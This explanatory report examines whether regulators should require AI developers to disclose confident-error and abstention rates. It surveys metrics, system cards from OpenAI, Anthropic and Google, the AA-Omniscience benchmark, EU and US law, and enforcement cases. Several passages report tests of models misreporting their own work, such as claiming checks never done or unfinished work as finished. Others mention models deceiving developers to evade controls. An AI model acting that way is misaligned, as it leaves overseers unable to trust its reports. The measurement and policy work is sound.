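# Should regulators require AI developers to disclose confident-error and abstention rates?

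## What confident errors and abstentions are, and how they are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions by generating text, and some of that text is false, often with no sign of doubt in the wording. A wrong answer given without any sign of doubt is a confident error. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying that it does not know. Developers test for both and choose whether and how to publish the results.

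A hospital that wants a model to answer staff questions about drug doses, or a patient who asks a chatbot the same questions at home, would like to know how often an answer will be wrong without any warning. Neither can find out by trying a few questions. If a model makes such an error once in every fifty answers, someone who tests it with twenty questions has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no such error. The tester would also need to know the right answers already. When a model goes on sale, usually only its developer has tested it on enough questions to measure this rate.

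### Marking the responses

The simplest tests use short factual questions with a single right answer. Many are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. A person or another model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, wrong or an abstention.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used this three-way marking for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released. One example question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is wrong, because under their rules a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. Their grader was a version of ChatGPT with written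 instructions. They checked 300 of its marks themselves and disagreed with two.

Other responses are harder to classify. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models often responded to the incomplete version with a request for the missing detail. Under the study's rubric, these requests were abstentions, but both human raters marked many of them as wrong. The standard check, which compares two people's marks on the same responses, showed close agreement because both raters had made the same mistake. The team eventually reclassified 247 responses, about one in six of those to factual questions, as abstentions.

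An abstention can also misinform. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, so the right response is to abstain. Its close reading of 64 abstentions found that 11 contained false or invented information about a related subject. A three-way count records all 11 as abstentions, not errors.

### The rates that come out of the counts

C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions. If a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on the other 15, then C = 60, W = 25 and A = 15.

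| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | W / (C + W + A) | 25 of 100, or 25% |
| Error rate when answering | W / (C + W) | 25 of 85, or 29% |
| Error share of misses | W / (W + A) | 25 of 40, or 62.5% |
| Answer rate (coverage) | (C + W) / (C + W + A) | 85 of 100, or 85% |

The three error rates all have the 25 wrong answers as their numerator and differ only in their denominator. The overall error rate is the share of all test questions that the model answered wrongly. The error rate when answering is the share of the model's answers that were wrong. The error share of misses excludes the questions the model got right and is the share of the rest on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

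All three measures have been called the "hallucination rate", a hallucination being the field's word for a plausible falsehood generated by a model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the overall error rate. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the error rate when answering. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, uses it for the error share of misses. So does Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall that also counts partly correct answers as misses.

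The choice of formula makes a large difference when comparing real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two models from that year. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Their overall error rates are therefore 26% and 75%. Their error rates when answering are much closer, at 54% and 76%. Their error shares of misses are 33% and 99%.

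Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, would have put the older model slightly ahead. It counts errors and abstentions the same way, so two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on a range of named subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave responses that matched the reference description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on almost 59%, nearly all of the difference being due to Llama abstaining more often.

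Developers sometimes publish a rate without making its formula clear. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a document published with the models to report their tests and risks, introduces its hallucination rate with the words "checking how often the model hallucinated". One of the tests behind the figure is PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted the results, which give an earlier model, o1, an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16. The wording allows two readings: if both figures are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of them, but if the 0.16 is a share of only the questions o1 answered, it answered about 9% of all questions incorrectly and abstained on about 44%. Outsiders could not find out which was meant by repeating the test, because OpenAI had, as far as Willison could tell, shared no further details of it.

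### When a wrong answer is a confident one

None of these rates measures confidence. W counts every wrong answer, whether the model stated it flatly or offered it as a guess. Kalai and colleagues describe their system of marking answers as correct, wrong or abstain as deliberately simple, and they would like tests to handle replies such as "I would guess" as well. A published overall error rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the confident-error rate. If 20 of the 25 wrong answers in the example showed no doubt, the model would have made confident errors on 20% of all questions. To get that figure, someone has to measure how sure each wrong answer sounded.

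One method is to have people sort answers by their wording. Sadi and colleagues used three levels: "hedged" for phrases such as "I think" or "might", "assertive" for words such as "definitely", and "qualified" for everything in between, including plain statements and milder terms such as "likely". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not hedged, but only 2.1% were assertive. The number of confident errors therefore depends heavily on whether the definition covers all wrong answers without a hedge or only the assertive ones. A plain false statement gives readers no more warning than an emphatic one, which favours the broader definition, although the "qualified" level did include some weak hedges.

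The same study allows a rough estimate of a full confident-error rate. When the questions were complete, the models answered 38.5% of prompts wrongly and hedged 22.3% of those wrong answers, so about 30% of these prompts got a wrong answer with no hedge. This rate should not be applied to everyday use, because many of the questions came from a collection designed to draw wrong answers from models, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models were not given.

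Software can also do the sorting. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a group of models instructed to score how sure a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it is true. This is cheaper than human rating, and it replaces three broad levels with a scale on which a regulator or researcher could set a cutoff. However, someone must also check the models' scores.

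The absence of a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is correct. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested models on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, found no reliable link between hedging and error across 5,460 free-text responses.

According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, often on few models. To calculate a confident-error rate, evaluators need to mark each answer right or wrong and measure the model's confidence in that same answer.

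### Calibration and the confidence threshold

A third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to rate each answer with a number. Calibration is how closely these ratings match how often the answers are correct.

A model gives 100 answers and states 80% confidence in each. It is well calibrated if 80 are right and overconfident if only 60 are.

The idea is familiar from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days for which the forecast gave an 80% chance. Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models for their best guess and a percentage for how confident they were in it. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, which suggests that the percentages are somewhat informative, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. The team also asked each model the same question 100 times, on the theory that a model gives an answer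 more often when it is more confident in it. More frequent answers were also right more often.

Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right on one question in ten, and states 10% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for looking up facts. Calibration gives users a basis for deciding which answers to trust.

Stated percentages also allow a sharper definition of confident errors, because the cutoff can be set at a specific level. If the cutoff is 80%, a wrong answer given at 90% confidence counts as a confident error and one given at 60% does not. A confidence threshold applies the same idea before the model answers. The model should answer if its probability of being right is above the threshold and abstain if it is below. When Kalai and colleagues included such thresholds and the corresponding scoring rules in the questions, models abstained more as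 the threshold rose. Abstention rates therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tell models to answer only if they are confident, but chatbot users rarely give such an instruction.

### Abstention and safety refusal

For measuring error rates, an abstention is a response in which the model gives no answer because it lacks one it can rely on or because the question leaves out something it needs. A refusal on safety grounds is not an abstention in this sense, because it gives no information about the limits of the model's knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer.

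Researchers often use one word for both abstaining from lack of knowledge and refusing on grounds such as safety. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer, then separates three reasons for it: the question may be unanswerable, the model may not be confident enough, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Bang and colleagues use "false refusal" when a model replies that it lacks the knowledge to answer a question they expect it to be able to answer, though such a reply is plainly an abstention.

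Graders can also merge safety refusals and abstentions. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on how models store information, puts "does not know", refusals and vague replies under a single label in its grading instructions. This probably changes little on trivia, where few questions call for a safety refusal, but it might change more on medical questions. If 5 of the 15 abstentions in the 100-question example were really safety refusals and the grader excluded them, the error share of misses would rise from 62.5% to 71%, even though the model's responses were the same.

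### What a disclosure mandate could specify

A disclosure mandate legally requires developers to publish specified reliability figures. It does not by itself require them to reach a specified level of reliability, so a developer whose model is wrong half the time complies by publishing that fact.

The law could require reports from the developer of the model, from a company that builds the model into a product such as hospital software, or from both. The figures could go to the public, to business customers or only to a regulator, which might then publish a summary. An independent auditor could rerun the tests, check the developer's records or not be involved. The law would also have to specify when a new report is due, since developers update models after release.

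If a rule asked only for a "hallucination rate", the developer in the example could honestly report 25%, 29% or 62.5%. A more exact rule could specify the formula, the questions, the instructions given to the model, its access to search, and how the grader treats hedges, clarification requests and safety refusals. It could also require the raw counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which anyone could calculate all four rates. Measuring confident errors would also require a count of the wrong answers given without a hedge or above a stated level of confidence.

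## What AI developers publish now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards for their models, but they have no common format for reporting wrong answers. OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which earlier models made mistakes. Anthropic uses short factual questions and reports abstentions separately. Google has declined to give a hallucination rate for at least one recent model. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from an outside company, is the closest to a common measurement.

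### OpenAI: conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on hallucinations. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and tests the new model on them. It reports the share of responses that contain any factual error and how often the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged.

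The questions come from real conversations, which is an advantage over trivia. But OpenAI picked those conversations because they are especially prone to hallucination, and it warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the test misses false answers that sounded right and that nobody checked, which are the errors users most need warning about.

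The selection may also make new models look better than they are, since every conversation in the set is one that some earlier model got wrong. OpenAI makes a similar point elsewhere in the card about its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected older models to do badly on these tests because it had built the prompts to defeat them. The hallucination section has no such caution about comparing models.

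OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement is largest at the settings where the model responds fastest and reasons least. The rates appear only in a chart. The text of the section gives no abstention rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge and how much from declining to answer more often. It also gives no accuracy figure for this test, although OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card gave one for PersonQA. The text also omits confidence intervals, which OpenAI includes for some of its jailbreak tests.

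Two other tests in the card concern false statements a model makes about its own work. In one, OpenAI sets a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. In the other, it counts misleading reports in coding tasks, such as a claim to have checked something the model never checked. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was about ten times Astra's on the search test and about four times Astra's on the coding test. The text gives these ratios without the underlying rates, so a tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%.

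### The revised hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also announced Astra in a blog post that gave a single hallucination rate, which the company changed twice in little more than a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked the changes for Fortune using archived copies of the post.

| When (US Eastern time) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
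| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with a lower rate. Most readers would have seen only the republished version. OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing software had caused the interruption, then that an internet outage had. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

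An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. This was a general explanation for all the changed scores. Forlini reports no separate explanation for the hallucination rate or its return to 4.2%.

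A drop of 2.2 percentage points is small for a model that scores 80% on a mathematics test, but it cuts a 4.2% rate by about half. The revision also changed the comparison with the older model. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's on the original figures and almost five times on the revised ones.

Whether chance could explain the change depends on the size of the test. If each run covered 500 responses, two independent runs of the same model would differ by 2.2 points or more about one time in twenty. With 5,000 responses, they would almost never differ by that much. Outsiders could not do this calculation for the real test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. The term "hallucination rate" alone also doesn't identify which of the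 card's two rates is meant, if either. My best reading is that the first results were restored, since both models' figures went back to exactly their first values, and a third run would be unlikely to reproduce both.

The motive is harder to judge. Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing. But OpenAI went back to the less favorable hallucination rate, and some of its other changes helped a competitor. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of health advice for clinicians rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. On a mathematics test, its score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late shifts are common because companies are still settling the model version and grading setup in the last days before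 a launch. He wants companies to report how the assessment changed whenever they revise a score.

OpenAI already records corrections in a dated change log in the system card. In an entry for September 22, it reported correcting Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. None of the log's entries, which run to September 29, are about hallucinations.

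### Anthropic: correct, wrong and abstained

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, comes closer to providing the raw counts that a strict rule might require. Anthropic tested the model closed-book on the public questions from AA-Omniscience and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. A chart shows the share of responses in each category for Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models. Readers can calculate all three error rates and the answer rate from those shares.

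The text contains only one number, a net score of 0.57, which Anthropic describes as correct responses minus incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero. The score is presumably a share of all questions, since a difference between two counts would be a whole number. That would put the share of correct answers 57 percentage points above the share of incorrect ones. Many combinations produce that score, so the chart is the more useful disclosure. For example, a model could get 57% right and abstain on the rest, or get 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong without abstaining.

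Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score hides this change because the additional correct and incorrect answers nearly cancel out. Mythos 5.1 scores slightly lower than Mythos 5, but the difference is within the error bars. Anthropic includes this finding in the card's executive summary. OpenAI's summary of the Astra card lists seven safety points, none of them about hallucinations.

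Those error bars are probably wide. Jackson and colleagues made 600 AA-Omniscience questions public when they launched the test in November 2025. With 600 questions, a net score of 0.57 has a 95% margin of plus or minus 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on how often the model abstains. Small differences between models on this test therefore mean little. Anthropic does not give the number of questions in this part of the card, although it reports using 904 prompts for the next test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

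AA-Omniscience normally has a fourth grade for partly correct answers, and Anthropic does not explain how it counted them in its three categories. Anthropic also ran the test on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same underlying model with additional safeguards. When these block a request, for example about biology or cybersecurity, an older Claude model may take over the conversation, so a member of the public may sometimes get an answer from a model other than the one these shares describe.

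Like the AA-Omniscience grades, Anthropic's three shares do not separate a flat false statement from a hedged guess. The card also reports other measures of misleading behaviour, based on about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model. Anthropic scored how far the model misrepresented files or earlier messages and how far it claimed to have finished work that it had not. The results have 95% intervals, but they are average scores on a scale with a maximum of 10, so they do not show what percentage of answers are wrong.

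Anthropic has also changed its factual tests from card to card. It used three closed-book tests for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of that model's card. One was 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of the questions and unsure on 12.9%, so it was wrong on 27% of all questions and 31% of those it answered. The factual hallucinations section of the September card includes only AA-Omniscience, so readers cannot compare the two models on 100Q-Hard.

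### Google: a named limitation without a rate

Google publishes model cards frequently. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 with dates in 2026 in its Gemini section, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated on October 13. The index describes the cards as simple, structured overviews.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August 2026, states that the model may have some of the general limitations of foundation models, "such as hallucinations", and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations. Other Gemini cards use similar cross-references. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, for instance, relies on the Gemini 3 Flash card for details of training data and hardware. The warning about hallucinations applies to every large language model and gives a hospital or a patient no indication of how often to expect a false answer.

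Google has also refused a direct request to disclose hallucination rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, a news digest based on reporting by Timothy Beck Werth for Mashable. The digest calls this particularly concerning because Google is building Gemini deeply into everyday products.

Google's silence about one model's error rate is unlikely to be due to a lack of suitable tests, since its own researchers have built factuality benchmarks that cover answers from memory, search results and supplied documents. An unpublished rate also doesn't show that a model performs badly. When Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Argon in its high-reasoning setting, errors made up 4% of the model's misses, the lowest share on the leaderboard. A customer who took that silence as a sign of high error rates across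 Google's range would have been wrong about Argon.

### AA-Omniscience: measurement from outside

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of them, designed AA-Omniscience and runs it independently of the developers, so every model gets the same questions and instructions. The models tested include some whose developers publish no comparable figure and some with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 3.1 405B.

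The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because they are economically important and people in them already use language models heavily. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case had addressed a point of contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when a piece of software documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on a particular source text.

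The team also tested models from many leading companies on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult. The resulting error rates show how models behave near the limits of their knowledge and, as with OpenAI's flagged conversations, are much higher than a user would see on easy questions.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The grader was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than the grades from the three other models they tried.

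With P for partly correct answers, and C, W and A as before, the benchmark's two main measures are:

- Net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + A)
- Error share of misses = W / (P + W + A)

A net score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. A model that abstained on every question would also score zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Every real model answered at least 42% of the questions, and all but one answered at least 65%.

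Only three models had a net score above zero in that first round. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. Wrong answers made up 81% of the questions GPT-5 did not get right, and 64% of those Grok 4 did not get right.

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the full set of questions once. To check that one run was enough, the team repeated the test ten times for some models and found a standard deviation in the net score of less than 0.005. This figure probably refers to the score before it is multiplied by 100, which would make it less than half a point. Repeated runs on the same questions therefore agree closely, but the check doesn't measure how much the score would change with different questions.

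In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell because the questions changed, the company notes, not because the models got worse. The current set has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of 0.2 points. Anthropic's use of the public questions therefore probably did not distort its results much, at least if the same was true of the older version it used.

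The benchmark's new version also helps to explain why two published figures appear to conflict. Anthropic reports 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, which would be 57 on the benchmark's usual scale, while Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 a net score of 46. The underlying model is the same, but the new benchmark's questions are harder, and Fable 5.1, the public release, can pass a request to another model.

Artificial Analysis' headline figures do not include a separate abstention rate, but readers can partly work it out from them. Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning setting, was right on 68% of the questions. Its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22%, which leaves 10% for abstentions and partly correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. Those figures imply that it was right on about 59% of all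 questions, was wrong on about 5%, and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on more than a third. Fable therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

Outside testers can make reporting mistakes too. Jackson and colleagues gave the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku as 28% in one sentence of the original launch announcement and 26% in another. Readers could resolve the discrepancy by checking the accompanying paper, which gives the formula and a figure of 26%.

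The table sets the published material side by side.

| Publisher and model | Test | Rates published | Abstention | Intervals or counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Responses with any error; repeats of the flagged error | No rate in the text | None in the text of the hallucination section |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Public AA-Omniscience questions | Correct, wrong and abstained shares; net score | Yes, in a chart | Error bars, but no question count in that section |
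| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | No hallucination test result disclosed | Declined to give a hallucination rate | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Artificial Analysis, many models | 3,000 closed-book questions (version 1.1) | Accuracy; error share of misses; net score | Only combined with partly correct answers, by subtraction | Question count; one run per model |

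## What the law already requires developers to say about errors

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to publish error or abstention rates. The EU's AI Act will require accuracy figures for certain high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these address catastrophes, not everyday factual mistakes. Deception law covers the accuracy figures that a company chooses to advertise, so a company that advertises none faces little legal risk under it.

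### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems with high-risk uses. Annex III lists some of these uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. That level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, one of the Act's explanatory notes. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use.

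Article 13, which governs those instructions, requires the declared level to be one that the provider has tested and that customers can expect in use. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. For a drug-dose tool, that might mean a warning that it is less accurate on doses for children.

Neither article names a metric. A provider could declare a system "60% accurate" without saying how many of the other responses were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. An authority could argue that the error rate is a "relevant" metric for any system that can abstain, but the wording does not settle the point.

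These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems under Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they now start on December 2, 2027 for systems under Annex III and August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I.

The duties will depend on what a system is sold for. If a hospital's drug-dose tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, its supplier will have to declare an accuracy level from August 2028. A patient who asks a general chatbot about a dose at home will get no such declaration, because the developer did not sell the chatbot for that purpose. If the supplier and the model's developer are different companies, the supplier has to make the declaration.

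### Documents about general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, which began to apply to new models in August 2025. They must keep technical documentation of the model's testing and results. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The table compares these documents with those for high-risk systems.

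| Document | What it must contain about errors | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | Accuracy levels and metrics of the provider's choosing | The organisation using the system; for most Annex III systems, also a public EU database | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | A description of the accuracy metrics | Authorities and assessment bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
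| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Test results, with no error rate specified | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| Information for companies building on the model | Capabilities and limitations, with no error rate specified | Those companies | August 2025 |
| Summary of training content | Nothing | The public | August 2025 |

The Act places further duties on developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. They must document their evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The AI Office could therefore probably obtain a hallucination rate that a developer had already measured, and the formula behind it. But the Act does not list factual error among the things developers must measure, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

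The companies that build on a model may learn less about its errors than the AI Office does. A developer could argue that it is enough to warn that the model can hallucinate, as Google's Gemini cards do, because the warning describes a limitation. But that warning would not help a hospital supplier work out what accuracy to declare. The supplier would have to test its finished tool anyway, since its instructions to the model and any access to search would change the error rate.

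Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### The missing standard for accuracy metrics

A technical standard could specify the metric that Article 15 leaves open. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Most providers would have a strong reason to report whatever the standard requires them to measure.

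The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. In guidance that was current in March 2026, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, listed it as still under development and offered non-binding advice to use until the harmonised standards are approved. Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research to inform the standards and benchmarks.

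An older international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, is a poor fit for chatbots because it deals with classification, where a system sorts items into fixed categories. Its planned replacement will add regression, clustering and recommendation, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. None of these tasks involves answering a question in free text with the option of saying "I don't know".

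### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal counterpart to these duties. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reported for Reuters that developers have no broad legal duty to disclose even dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data, but a wrong answer is not a cybersecurity incident or a data leak.

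Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, the law's term for a model trained with very large amounts of computing power. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

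SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people by giving them wrong drug doses, one conversation at a time, would probably fall outside the definition.

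The law prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires reports of certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither provision applies when a model gives a user the wrong date for a court ruling.

A developer can meet SB 53's publication duty through a system card. The same document may contain legally required risk summaries and a voluntary section on hallucinations, without labeling which is which. Anthropic was free to drop its 100Q-Hard results from the September card, and OpenAI could drop the hallucination section from its next card without breaching SB 53.

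New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and resemble California's law. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits concern the same kind of severe risk, not factual accuracy, but an audit duty would be a useful model for reliability reporting because outsiders cannot currently check most developers' internal tests.

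### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Consumer protection law, by contrast, generally lets companies decide what to claim about a product, but penalises claims that are false, misleading or unsupported. In September 2024, Texas applied this principle to a published hallucination rate.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' care and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit. To use either figure, a hospital would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or patients.

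Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products. His office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. The allegation fell under the state's general law on deceptive trade practices because Texas had no specific rule on AI error rates.

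Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement concerned only that rate. It also objected to the Attorney General's press release because the agreement did not mention the safety of its products.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks clinical summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the hallucinations are real and severe, and corrects them. On this description, the reported rate depends heavily on how many severe hallucinations the second AI catches. If it catches only half, and physicians see only what it flags, the true rate is twice the reported one. A claim of under 1 in 100,000 also requires a very large sample. Pieces said that the industry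 had no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries and that it had spent several years building its own.

The Texas attorney general and Pieces settled without a fine, through an assurance of voluntary compliance. If Pieces uses a metric to advertise its products' accuracy, it must disclose what the metric means and the "method, procedure, or any other process" used to calculate it, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Alternatively, Pieces can have a third-party auditor substantiate the figures, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces must also tell customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. The agreement runs for five years, but Pieces can ask to end it after one.

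A mandate could require both a definition and an audit, since they solve different problems. A hospital can see from the definition what the company counted, but it still has to trust the count. An auditor can check the count, but if the hospital sees only the approved figure, it may not know what that figure leaves out.

No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was accurate, and the settlement did not provide a different one. It did not require Pieces to keep publishing a rate either, so the company could comply by removing the number from its marketing.

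### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has brought a similar case over a simpler product. Workado sold an AI Content Detector, which predicts whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado claimed the detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review reports that independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared to a coin toss.

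The gap seems to have arisen largely because the claim covered more kinds of text than the product was built for. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of texts, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. A rate can be accurate for one set of texts and badly misleading for another, just as a chatbot's error rate on trivia may be a poor guide to its error rate on drug doses.

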